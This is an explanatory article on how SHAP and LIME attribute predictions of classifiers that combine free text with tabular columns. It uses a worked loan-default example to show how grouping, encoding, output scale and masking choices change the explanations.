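# SHAP and LIME on classifiers that combine text and tabular data: how the explanations are made and when they mislead

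## What SHAP and LIME compute for a single prediction

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are methods for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. Each method assigns every part of the input a number that represents how far that part pushed the model's output up or down. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and connected both methods to the Shapley value, an older idea from game theory.

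A mixed classifier takes free text and table columns as input. *Benchmarking Multimodal AutoML for Tabular Data with Text Fields* (Shi, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) uses projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter as an example. Each project has a free-text title and description, along with a funding goal, country and currency, and the classifier predicts whether the project will reach its goal. Hospitals hold similar data, with clinicians' notes alongside structured records, and Burton, Farrell and colleagues extended SHAP to cover that combination.

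A hypothetical loan model takes one application, made up of a table row and a free-text note from the applicant. It outputs a score f between 0 and 1, where higher means a greater estimated risk of default. In one application, column C holds "employed = no" and the note contains the phrase "lost my job" (T). The model outputs 0.8, and a loan officer wants to know how much C and T contributed to that score.

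### Four ways to build a mixed classifier

The simplest way to combine text and tabular data in a classifier is to take a weighted average of two models' predictions. A developer trains one model on the text and another on the tabular columns, multiplies the text model's prediction by a weight w and the tabular model's by 1 − w, and adds the results. Burton and Al Moubayed (2023) did this in *SHAP Explanations for Multimodal Text-Tabular Models*, using fine-tuned language models for the text and LightGBM, a decision-tree method, for the columns, with text weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

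A stacked model replaces the fixed weights with a third model that learns how to combine the two predictions. In both of these studies, the third model also received the original table columns, so it could learn, for example, to give the text model's prediction more weight for self-employed applicants. Column C then affects the output both through the table model and directly as an input to the third model.

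In the all-text build, a program writes every column out as a string such as "employed: no", joins the strings to the note, and passes the result to one language model. This loses some detail. Shi and colleagues rounded numbers to three significant digits, and their model took at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the pipeline trimmed the longest field until the input fitted. The model might never receive the end of a long note. *TabSHAP* (2026) applies SHAP to recent language models of this kind, which receive a table row as a series of "key:value" strings.

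The fourth build is a single neural network with separate branches. A language model turns the text into a vector (a list of numbers that represents it), and smaller networks do the same for the tabular columns. The final layers compute the prediction from the joined vectors. Developers train all the branches together.

A weighted average of a text-only model and a table-only model is a sum, so the phrase T has the same effect on the score whatever the column C holds. Suppose the loan data show that either sign of unemployment alone raises the risk by 0.6, and the second adds nothing. A weighted average cannot reproduce this pattern, because if C alone adds 0.6 and T alone adds 0.6, the two together must add 1.2. The other three builds can reproduce it. Shi and colleagues give this limitation of weighted averages as a reason to prefer stacking, or a network that takes both kinds of input.

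In 2021, Shi and colleagues found small differences in predictive performance. Across 18 tables, half of them used for classification, the average scores were 0.662 for all-text, 0.664 for the joined network, 0.676 for the weighted average and 0.684 for the stack. These averages mix accuracy with two other measures, so differences in the third decimal mean little. Both ensembles, the weighted average and the stack, included the joined network in place of a text-only model, which makes them stronger than ensembles that simply pair a text model with a table model.

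It has since become common to turn each text cell into a vector, add the vector's entries to the table as ordinary columns, and train a table model on the result. Shi and colleagues got an average of only 0.638 with this method when they took the vectors from a language model fine-tuned on each task's text. The method did better in *STRABLE* (2026), where, across 108 tables and 445 pipelines, such two-step pipelines beat the networks that learn from strings and numbers end to end. This is only partial evidence about mixed classifiers, because 76 of the 108 tasks predict a number and only about 8% of the string columns hold free text. In *Towards Benchmarking Foundation Models for Tabular Data With Text*, Mráz, Das and colleagues (2025) chose 13 tables with real free text and found that the text raised the score on most of them. On their fraud dataset, accuracy with one recent table model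 rose from 0.852 to 0.962.

The way a model combines text and tabular data affects its SHAP explanations. Burton and Al Moubayed took 100 test rows from each of nine classification datasets, ranked the inputs of each row by SHAP, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. When they swapped one language model for another, the average τ was about 0.7. Between an all-text model and a stacked model trained on the same data, it was 0.25. Some disagreement is expected, since models that compute different functions should get different explanations. But a SHAP chart from an all-text model is a poor guide to the stacked model that replaces it, even if the two are equally accurate. A chart from a weighted average would be a better guide, since the average τ between weighted averages and stacked models was 0.55 to 0.63, depending on the text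 weight.

### Attribution, post hoc explanation and faithfulness

An attribution is the score an explanation method gives to one unit of the input for one prediction. A unit is whatever the method scores as a single item, such as a word, a sentence, a column, or a whole note. The loan example has two units, C and T, and the rest of the application stays fixed.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish attribution from explanation and causal effect, which people often confuse with it. Explanation is the wider category, and also includes rules, similar past cases and descriptions of what would have changed the decision. A causal effect is a claim about what happens under an intervention, and supporting one requires assumptions about how the data arose. An attribution of 0.3 for "lost my job" is about the classifier's output, and is not evidence on whether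 losing a job makes people default.

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) classifies SHAP and LIME as post hoc methods, which explain a finished model. The alternative is a model transparent enough to need no separate explainer, such as a short decision tree. SHAP and LIME are also model-agnostic. They use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they apply to any of the builds above.

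A post hoc explanation is separate from the model, so it can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model's output depends on, not how convincing it looks. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local faithfulness, which means the explanation must match how the model behaves near the input being explained.

A text-only example in the 2016 LIME paper shows that an explanation can clash with human intuition and still be faithful to the classifier. A classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME gave high weight to words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. There is good reason to think the classifier did rely on such words, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Because a faithful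 explanation of a bad model should clash with human intuition, the user studies in which Lundberg and Lee found SHAP closer to human intuition than competing methods are weak evidence that SHAP is faithful.

### The Shapley value

To score C and T separately, one needs the model's output when only some of the units are present. Write v(S) for the output when the units in the set S are kept and the others are absent. Ordinary classifiers do not accept inputs with holes in them, so something has to stand in for an absent unit. The rule that supplies it is the masker; for a column, it commonly draws values from other rows, the background data. (Whether the replacement should be likely given the units that remain is the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP.)

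Let the loan model behave in the "either is enough" way:

- v(neither) = 0.2
- v(C alone) = 0.8
- v(T alone) = 0.8
- v(both) = 0.8

How much of the rise from 0.2 to 0.8 belongs to C? If C comes first, it adds 0.6 and T adds nothing. If T comes first, it is the other way round. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley met the same difficulty in 1951, with players who share the proceeds of a joint venture and whose contributions depend on who has already joined. His answer was to average over every order of joining. For a set N of M units, the Shapley value of unit i is

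$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in the output when i is added to the units in S. The fraction is the share of all M! orders in which exactly those units come before i. With two units there are two orders, so C gets (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3, and T gets (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.3. SHAP reports these two attributions with a base value of 0.2, the output with neither unit present.

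Four axioms single out this division, and no other division satisfies them all:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to v(N) minus the base value. Here 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.8 − 0.2.
- Symmetry: two units that make the same change to every set of other units get the same attribution, as C and T do.
- Null player: a unit that never changes the output gets zero. A file number that the loan model ignores would be one.
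- Linearity: if the output is a weighted sum of two models' outputs, each attribution is the same weighted sum of the attributions for the two models.

Linearity makes the weighted-average classifier easier to explain. A word has no effect on the table model, so its Shapley value in the whole classifier is its value in the text model multiplied by that model's weight, w. The analyst can therefore explain the two models separately and scale the results, provided that the average is taken on the same output that the attributions describe. No such simple rule holds for a stacked model.

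Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from three properties. Local accuracy corresponds to efficiency. Missingness requires that a unit missing from the input have an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that a unit's attribution not fall when the model changes so that the unit's contribution grows or stays the same in every context.

These theorems cover how to divide up v but leave the choice of v open. Sarpong and Commey say this choice is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. The attributions, though unique for a given v, also don't preserve everything in it. If the loan model is changed so that its output rises only when both signs of unemployment are present, with outputs of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the Shapley values are again 0.3 and 0.3 from a base of 0.2. The two models therefore have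 identical SHAP explanations for this application, even though they treat an applicant with only one sign in opposite ways.

### LIME's regression

LIME starts from altered copies of the input. A mask z′ is a row of ones and zeros, one entry for each unit, where 1 means "kept" and 0 means "absent". For each mask, LIME builds the altered copy z, runs the classifier on it and records f(z). It then fits a simple model g to the recorded outputs, usually a linear one:

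$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i$$

The slopes φᵢ are the attributions. LIME chooses g to minimise

$$\sum_{z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The first term is a weighted sum of squared errors. The weight π is large for copies close to the original input x and shrinks as the distance D grows, and the width σ controls how fast it shrinks. The second term, Ω, penalises complicated explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues used it as a hard limit of K words in their text experiments. LIME first selects K units and then fits slopes for those alone. With K = 1, the loan explanation would show only one of C and T, although the model treats them alike.

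If we drop the limit, use each of the four possible masks once and weight them equally, each slope is the average output with the unit minus the average output without it. (Real LIME samples its masks at random.) This gives 0.8 − (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.3 for C, and also 0.3 for T. LIME therefore gives the same two attributions as SHAP. But its intercept φ₀ is 0.35, so the fitted model predicts 0.35 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.95 for the actual application, whereas the classifier outputs 0.8.

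The fit is correct, but a flat sheet cannot pass through all four of these points, so least squares leaves a misfit of 0.15 at each mask. The fit accounts for two thirds of the variance in the four outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the quality of the fit on the altered copies and presenting it with the explanation. Here, that would show the loan officer that the slopes simplify the model a good deal.

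LIME's formula, however, gives less weight to copies further from the full application. Suppose the weight halves with each unit removed: 1 for the full application, ½ for each copy with one unit absent, and ¼ for the copy with neither. (The exponential formula gives this pattern for straight-line distance between masks, at a suitable width.) The slopes then fall from 0.3 to 0.2. In general, if each removal multiplies the weight by r, each slope in this example is 0.6r/(1 + r). This goes to zero as r does, so each unit seems to matter less as the fit becomes more local. The reason is that removing one unit changes nothing while the other is still there, and the prediction drops to 0.2 only in the most distant copy, which has the least weight.

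### KernelSHAP: the same regression with other weights

Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME and the Shapley value share the additive form of g. If the Shapley value is the only additive explanation with their three properties, then LIME's regression should produce it under some choice of weights. They found the choice. Set Ω to zero, keep the squared error, and weight each mask with |z′| units kept by

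$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

The solution is then exactly the set of Shapley values for the v that the masker defines. This method is KernelSHAP.

The denominator is zero for the empty mask and the full mask, so their weights are infinite. In practice, these two data points become constraints. g must equal the model's output when all units are absent, which fixes the base value, and when all units are present, which fixes the total. In the loan example, the constraints are φ₀ = 0.2 and φ_C + φ_T = 0.6. The two remaining masks have equal weight, so the regression minimises (0.6 − φ_C)² + (0.6 − φ_T)² under these constraints, which gives φ_C = φ_T = 0.3.

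KernelSHAP's finite weights are also largest for copies that are nearly complete or nearly empty, whereas LIME's weights fall steadily with distance from the original. With ten units, KernelSHAP gives a weight of 0.1 to a mask that keeps one unit or nine, but only about 0.0014 to a mask that keeps five. Because LIME's weights were chosen as a reasonable measure of closeness, its slopes are not in general Shapley values and need not add up to the prediction.

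| Units kept | Model output | SHAP | LIME, equal weights | LIME, weight halves per removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| C alone | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| T alone | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Attribution of C and of T | | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The last three columns give the additive models' predictions, and each model is wrong somewhere. SHAP's model is exact at both ends but off by 0.3 in the middle, a larger error than any in the equal-weight fit. SHAP's attributions sum to the right total by construction, even for models that a sum describes badly, so efficiency is a weak argument for faithfulness.

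The agreement at 0.3 also depends on having only two units. If there is a third sign of unemployment that is enough by itself, such as a second phrase in the note, SHAP gives each of the three 0.6/3 = 0.2, while LIME with equal weights gives each 0.15.

### The question behind each number

A SHAP value is how much a unit adds to the output when units are added one at a time, from an input with every unit absent to the actual input, averaged over all orders of adding them. A LIME slope is how much the prediction rises when a unit is present, according to the linear model that best fits the classifier around this input. The slope depends on how the weights define "around", which is why C's slope moved from 0.3 to 0.2 when the weights changed.

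The loan officer may have had a third question, whether the score would have been lower without "employed = no". It would not have been, because the output stays at 0.8 with T still in the note. An attribution of 0.3 for C, by either method, is consistent with this, since it does not mean that correcting the column would lower the score by 0.3.

SHAP and LIME both run the model on altered copies of the input. *Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* (2026), whose models combine clinical notes with time series, describes SHAP as hiding parts of the input and measuring how the prediction changes. Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026) apply LIME's approach to mixed inputs in *LEMON*, fitting a single surrogate model across images, text and table columns. They also treat the classifier as a black box.

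Running the model on every possible copy is rarely feasible. Two units give four masks, but a 50-word note with 20 tabular columns gives 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹. In practice, both methods therefore use a sample of masks, so the attributions are estimates.

The copies can also be inconsistent. If the masker replaces "employed = no" with "employed = yes", then v(T alone) is the model's output for an applicant who is employed according to the table but has lost their job according to the note. Such a copy is an off-data input if the training data contains no application like it. The model still returns a number for it, here 0.8. If that number had been 0.2, SHAP would have attributed the whole 0.6 to C and nothing to T.

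## Choosing what counts as a feature: words, columns or embeddings

The loan example treated column C and the phrase T as single units, so each got one score. An analyst could also score the phrase's three words separately, or the whole note at once, and could explain the log-odds of default rather than the probability. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) points out that additive explanations like SHAP allow any grouping of a model's inputs, such as tokens into words. Shapley's axioms do not favour any grouping, but different groupings give different scores for the same model and loan application.

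In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that attribution scores for these models have no fixed meaning until the analyst states which inputs can receive credit, what stays fixed, and which of the model's scores is being explained. Classifiers that combine text and tabular data require the same choices, although Nguyen treats classifiers as the simple case because they have a single output. For example, when a classifier takes all its input as text, the analyst has to decide whether the column names and the instructions around the data get their own scores.

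### Splitting the note

Suppose the loan model still behaves in the "either is enough" way, but the analyst now scores three words of the note separately, and each word alone would raise the output from 0.2 to 0.8. Whichever of the four units (C and the three words) comes first adds the whole 0.6. Each is equally likely to come first, so each gets 0.15. C's share falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and the text's total rises from 0.3 to 0.45.

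Phrases often work the other way, because "lost", "my" and "job" mean little apart. If the model reacts to the phrase only when all three words are present, C adds 0.6 in three out of four orders and nothing in the rest, where all three words come before it. C therefore gets 0.45 and each word gets 0.05.

| Units scored | C | Text in total |
|---|---|---|
| C and the whole phrase | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C and three words, each enough alone | 0.15 | 0.45 |
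| C and three words, all three needed | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The models in the last two rows give identical outputs when the phrase is complete or entirely absent. They differ only on fragments such as "my job" without the verb, which few applicants would write. So when each word is a feature, how credit is divided between the text and the table can depend on how the model handles inputs unlike real applications.

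For some models, splitting the note into words does not change how credit is divided between the note and the columns. *groupShapley* (2021) shows that the score of a group treated as one unit equals the sum of its members' separate scores if the groups are statistically independent and the model is a sum of one term per group. A weighted average of a text model and a table model is such a sum, so the split does not shift credit when it is explained with interventional SHAP. This is not guaranteed for the stacked, all-text and joined-network builds.

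*Shapley Sets* (2023) proposes the opposite remedy, grouping inputs that interact into one unit. In the loan example, C and T would form one unit with a score of 0.6. This avoids dividing the score arbitrarily between them, but the loan officer no longer learns how much came from the note. In a model with many interactions between text and columns, one unit could also contain most of the application.

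More recent work on text alone mostly uses units larger than a word. *CafGa* (2025) argues that larger units need fewer model runs and are easier to interpret. Some of the methods it reviews score paragraphs first and split only the highest-scoring one. Others group words by a sentence's grammar. With top-down splitting, a paragraph whose sentences push the prediction in opposite directions can score near zero and never get split. For a loan note, whole clauses are a sensible default because they keep "not" with "lost my job" and are few enough to read. Tokens are usually too small, and in an all-text build they can even split a column value.

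### Adding up scores afterwards

Many analysts score small units and add them up later. *TokenShapley* (2025), which traces a language model's response to the text in its context, gets a sentence's score by summing the scores of its tokens. It also sums over the tokens of the response. The linearity axiom justifies this second sum, because each response token is a separate output, but the axiom does not cover merging inputs. As the table above shows, the scores of three words can sum to 0.45 when the phrase as one unit would get 0.30.

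*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also sums scores within groups, on the grounds that the group scores then still add up to the model's output minus the base value. That is true if every input belongs to exactly one group. The sum can be reported as long as nobody presents it as the score the group would have had if it were treated as a single unit.

A larger problem is that scores can have opposite signs, so the text's total depends on how they are combined. Suppose the note has three tokens with scores of +0.30, −0.25 and +0.05. The absolute value of their sum is 0.10, whereas the sum of their absolute values is 0.60. If a column scores 0.20, the text ranks below it by the first measure and far above it by the second. The first measures the text's net effect, while the second adds up the effects in both directions and so grows with the number of units.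 By the second measure, fifty words with scores of ±0.01, which could be only sampling error, would total 0.50. A claim that "the text mattered more than the table" therefore needs to come with the formula, particularly when it rests on absolute values, since a note nearly always has more units than a row has columns.

### One column or several

Many table models need categories to be one-hot coded, with a separate 0/1 column for each category. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) proved in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* that a smooth one-to-one recoding of a column, such as years into months, leaves every Shapley value unchanged if the model is otherwise the same. This result does not extend to one-hot coding, which changes the number of units being scored. The scores of a category's indicator columns do not in general sum to the category's own Shapley value, and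 the scores of the other columns change as well.

Amoukou and colleagues compared conditional SHAP scores with and without encoding a category as indicator columns. Their simulated table had a categorical column with three values and three continuous columns. The scores differed widely for almost all of the 1,000 observations, and some scores changed sign in the case they plot. They recommend keeping or removing all of a category's indicators together.

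The loan model can show the same effect. Suppose "employed" enters as two indicators, yes = 0 and no = 1, and either indicator is enough to raise the output. With T there are now three units, and each gets 0.2, so employment status totals 0.4 instead of 0.3. To compute this, SHAP has to run the model on a row where both indicators are 0 or both are 1. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical version in which a patient gets credit twice, once for being a non-smoker and once for not being a smoker.

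To give each original column a single score, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats the encoding step as part of the model. The function to explain is then f(x) = g(T(x)), where T is the preprocessing and g is the trained model. The explainer changes the original columns, and the preprocessing encodes the result. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, set up a census model this way. The explainers worked on 12 columns while the model received 106. If the explainers had worked on the encoded columns, "occupation" alone would have had 15 scores.

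### Probability or log-odds

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and 0.8 has log-odds of about 1.39. The scale has no upper limit, so more evidence can still noticeably raise the log-odds when the probability is already close to 1.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital triage note with two redundant warning flags. Removing one flag lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. The paper therefore computes SHAP in log-odds and regards the small probability scores as an artefact. Calling them an artefact seems too strong. The odds fall from about 90 to 1 to about 16 to 1, but someone who acts on the probability is right to regard a change of 0.046 as small. Log-odds scores are suited to measuring how much evidence the model found,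 but a user who wants to know what changed the probability they see needs scores in probability.

The choice between probability and log-odds can also change which of two units ranks higher. Suppose the loan application has a third unit, a column P for missed payments, and the model outputs 0.6 with C alone, 0.5 with T alone, 0.95 with C and P, and 0.99 with T and P. The Shapley value of C minus that of T is then the average of two differences in output, one without P and one with P. In probability these are +0.10 and −0.04, so C leads by 0.03. In log-odds they are +0.41 and −1.65, so T leads by 0.62.

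*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) compared explanations of a model's probability, log-odds and accept-or-reject decision. The same feature could get opposite signs for different outputs, and the most important feature could change. The disagreement between probability and log-odds disappeared when the overall variance was low.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) shows that even "SHAP in log-odds" can mean two things. When the masker draws several replacement values, the analyst can average the resulting log-odds, or average the probabilities and then convert to log-odds. If the log-odds are 0 in half the copies and 4 in the other half (probabilities of 0.5 and 0.98), the first method gives 2 and the second gives 1.05. In the weighted-average build, the probability is a sum of a text term and a table term, but the log-odds are not,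 so splitting the note can again move credit away from the columns when SHAP is computed in log-odds.

### Scores on embedding dimensions

When a pipeline turns the note into a vector and adds the entries to the table, SHAP scores each entry like any other column. *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* (Patro, Subhadarsani and Badam, 2026) describes a model that predicts whether patients with diabetes will return to hospital within 30 days. A clinical version of the language model BERT turns each note into 768 numbers, and a compression step reduces these to 32. XGBoost, a decision-tree method, takes the 32 components along with the hospital's columns and symptoms extracted from the note. SHAP ranked two of the components, bert_dim_15 and bert_dim_29, among the top fifteen features.

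A clinician cannot check a high score for bert_dim_15 against the note, because no word or sentence corresponds to that component. It is a weighted mix of 768 numbers, each an average over every token in the note. The score may still be perfectly faithful to the tree model, which does use that column.

A program wrote the synthetic notes from the structured record, using the diagnosis, glucose status, other conditions and medication. The ranking therefore cannot confirm, as Patro and colleagues say it does, that the notes contribute signal the record lacks. Adding the 32 components to the plain columns also slightly lowered the model's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, from 0.648 to 0.638. The two components probably stand in for information already in the columns.

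Treating the preprocessing as part of the model also helps here. If f includes the language model, the explainer can delete a clause from the note, recompute the vector and run the tree model on it, so the scores again apply to clauses. But in the readmission system, encoding a note took about 3.8 milliseconds and the XGBoost step less than 0.1, so each altered copy would take roughly forty times as long to process as with XGBoost alone.

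### Named features and whole fields

Another option is to replace the vector with columns that have readable names. Barlier and Skrlj (2026), in *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, had one language model propose categorical features of a text, about 90 at a time, and a cheaper language model label every row. A search procedure then kept the ten features that most improved a tree-based classifier. They applied this to Kickstarter project titles, Amazon book reviews and Stack Overflow questions, each accompanied by table columns.

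On each of the three datasets, one of these features had the highest average SHAP score. For Kickstarter, it was how specific the title's main noun is, with an average absolute score of 2.25, against 0.09 for the funding goal. (These scores are presumably in log-odds, since a probability cannot change by 2.25.) However, the comparison favours the new features because the classifier had no other access to the text, so anything it learned from the text had to come through those ten columns. When Barlier and Skrlj added embeddings and word-frequency features, predictions improved on every dataset, with AUC rising from 0.932 to 0.970 on Stack Overflow, so the best-performing models again contained unreadable dimensions.

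The paper calls the result a fully transparent audit trail, but SHAP traces a score back only as far as the label. It can show that "vague abstract core noun" lowered a project's score, but not why the second language model chose that label over "broad category noun", or which words led to it. The label may also be wrong. The readmission system also used a language model to extract named symptoms. On 500 notes that mixed Hindi and English, it found 40.2% of the symptoms, and only 45.2% of those it reported were correct, so a bar labelled "chest pain" may appear for a patient who has none.

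*TabSHAP* also uses the all-text build, but scores each written-out field, such as "age:50", as one unit. To treat a field as absent, it removes the field from the prompt and leaves the surrounding instructions unchanged. Each table column gets one score under its own name, without a second model to assign labels. A free-text note would also be one field, so its single score would not show which part of the note mattered. This problem does not arise in the method's two test datasets, on income and heart disease, because they contain only table columns.

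The scores also carry less information than ordinary SHAP values. *TabSHAP* defines v(S) as the similarity, measured with Jensen–Shannon divergence, between the model's class probabilities with the fields in S and those with all the fields. A field that raised the risk and a field that lowered it can both score high, and the chart does not show which is which. The method then subtracts the lowest score from all of them and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the loan application had C, T and a file number that the model ignores, C and T would get 0.5 each whether they had moved the output by 0.6 or by 0.006.

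*TabSHAP* also approximates Shapley values only loosely. It samples sets of fields and, for each field, takes the average v over the sets that include it minus the average over the sets that don't, weighting every sampled set equally. With enough samples, this difference approaches the slope that LIME gives when it weights all samples equally. That slope differs from the Shapley value once there are more than two units.

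### Binning a column

Numerical columns also involve a choice, since a pipeline can pass on an exact age or an age band. Hwang and colleagues studied this using census data with no text, covering 46,144 people in Virginia, and an XGBoost model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They retrained the model for each way of coding age or race.

Age scored lower on average when it was split into fewer bands, and for some people its rank moved by as much as 20 places. A move that large is possible in data with eight columns only because the ranking counts one-hot columns separately. Where age had been the most important feature, it often dropped by three to five places. Race scored lower on average whenever they merged all but one of its categories into "rest". Their race score is a sum over indicator columns, so the results of Amoukou and colleagues suggest that part of this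 drop could come from having fewer indicators.

Much of the change may be faithful. A model that receives age in a few wide bands has less to learn from it, so a lower score correctly describes that model. To test the effect of binning without retraining, Patel trained a random forest on UCI Adult, a 1994 US census extract with the same income question, and froze it. He then replaced each age in the forest's input with the midpoint of its band, using three, five or ten bands of either equal width or roughly equal numbers of people. He used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain the forest's predictions for the same 120 people under every coding. For comparison, he reran both methods on unbinned ages with different random seeds to measure how much the age score varied by chance.

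| Age bands | SHAP: median change in age score | Multiple of seed noise | LIME: median change in age score | Multiple of seed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 0.0215 | 59 | 0.0073 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.0013 | 0.6 |
| 10, equal width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 0.0062 | 17 | 0.0026 | 1.2 |
| 5, equal numbers | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 0.0022 | 1.0 |
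| 10, equal numbers | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.0002 | 0.1 |

SHAP's age score moved by more than its seed noise under all six codings, while LIME's did so only when age was coded in three bands. The two methods' raw changes are not comparable, because these SHAP scores are in probability and the LIME scores are slopes per standard deviation of the column. SHAP's changes reach 59 times its seed noise partly because that noise is only 0.00036, and the largest median change is only about two percentage points of probability.

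Binning barely changed the rankings. Under every coding, the median rank correlation between explanations with and without binning was at least 0.979, and the median overlap of the top three features was complete. Rerunning LIME with a new seed changed its ranking more than binning did. The forest's predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. But for 45% to 94% of people, depending on the coding, the SHAP score for age changed by more than seed noise could readily explain while the predicted class stayed the same.

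Patel cautions that the explainer is not the only cause, because binning also changes the forest's input. With three bands of equal width, everyone under about 41 enters the forest as a 29-year-old. He proves that, for KernelSHAP, this setup is equivalent to explaining the original forest for a person of the binned age, with the ages in the background data binned too. SHAP scores must also add up to the output minus the base value, so any change in the output has to appear in some unit's score, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb it. This may partly explain SHAP's larger response. Someone reading only the top three features would probably notice no difference between the codings, but someone quoting the exact score for age to a rejected applicant should also say how the pipeline coded age.

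## Computing SHAP values over words and columns together

When SHAP scores words and columns together, the masker supplies a substitute for each word or column that SHAP treats as absent. The usual substitutes for words differ in kind from those for columns, which limits how far word and column scores can be compared.

### What replaces an absent unit

For text, SHAP software usually replaces each absent token with a mask token, a special symbol that marks a hidden word. BERT-family language models learn this symbol in their first round of training, where they predict hidden words. That training hides only about 15% of the words, but SHAP often hides most of a note at once. As a result, many of the altered copies SHAP makes look unlike anything in the training text.

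A masker can also delete the absent words, as *TabSHAP* does with whole fields, or have a language model predict other words to fill the gap. In the note "I have not lost my job", the score for "not" depends on this choice because it compares the actual note with the altered ones. Deleting "not" leaves "I have lost my job", which reverses the meaning. A mask token leaves a visible gap. A predicted word might give "I have just lost my job" or "I have never lost my job", which an applicant might plausibly have written. Predicting the word from the rest of the note is a form of conditional SHAP.

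For a column, the masker takes replacement values from the background data, by default 100 rows. If b⁽ʲ⁾ is the j-th of B background rows, the output for a set S of kept units is

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} f\bigl(x_S,\,b^{(j)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

The masker keeps the applicant's values for the units in S, copies the other columns from row j and hides the other words. The explainer then averages the model's B outputs. This is interventional SHAP, since the values are copied without regard to the units in S, and some of the resulting inputs will fall outside the data distribution.

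### How the background sets the question

When S is empty, the formula gives the base value, which is the model's average output when each background row is paired with a fully hidden note. Suppose again that the loan model outputs 0.8 if the input contains at least one sign of unemployment and 0.2 otherwise. If a share q of the background rows have "employed = no", the base value is 0.2 + 0.6q, and C and T each get 0.3(1 − q).

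| Background rows | Share with "employed = no" | Base value | C | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed applicants | 0% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| All applicants | 10% | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Applicants who defaulted | 60% | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Unemployed applicants | 100% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The model and the application are the same in every row of the table, and only the question changes. With all applicants as background, the scores explain why this person's risk is higher than usual. With defaulters as background, they explain what sets this person apart from other defaulters, and unemployment hardly does. T's score falls along with C's, even though the masker treats the phrase the same way each time, because T adds nothing to a copy that already has "employed = no" from a background row. (A new random draw of rows from the same group also moves the scores a little.)

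This scheme replaces hidden columns with values from background rows, but it replaces hidden words with mask tokens. If every applicant lives in the same country, the country column scores exactly zero because every background row has the same value. A sentence that appears in every note, such as "I am applying for a loan", can still get a large score because the masker compares it with mask tokens, not with other people's notes. Column scores therefore measure the effect of differing from the background, while word scores also include the effect of having any text at all. The base value can also differ between two applicants with the same background rows, because a fully hidden long note contains more mask tokens than a short one.

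### Why a text-only masker fails on a written-out row

In the all-text build the row is already a string, so an analyst could pass it to SHAP's ordinary text masker. The masker splits the string into tokens and groups neighbours without regard to column boundaries. Burton and Al Moubayed show how this can go wrong with a film whose string contains "Runtime (Minutes): 98 | Rating: 6.8". One group runs from the 98 to the decimal point in 6.8. When that group is absent, the last digit of the rating follows the runtime label, and the string reads "Runtime (Minutes): 8". (They print it without mask tokens. With one in the gap, there would still be a stray 8 where the runtime belongs.) SHAP then scores the group using the model's prediction for what looks like an eight-minute film with no rating.

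The column names and separators also get scores, although they are identical in every row. Burton (2024) measured these scores in *Natural Language and Multimodal Text-Tabular Explanations using Large Language Models and SHAP*. In the film data, the description ranked first, its label ranked second, and other labels took the next six places. Every column's label outranked its value, except for the description. On four of the nine datasets, the labels got more credit in total than the values. One of the four is a news dataset whose all-text models were left out of the main study because they were too inaccurate. A field's length made no clear difference to its label's score, but fields with high-scoring values tended to have high-scoring labels.

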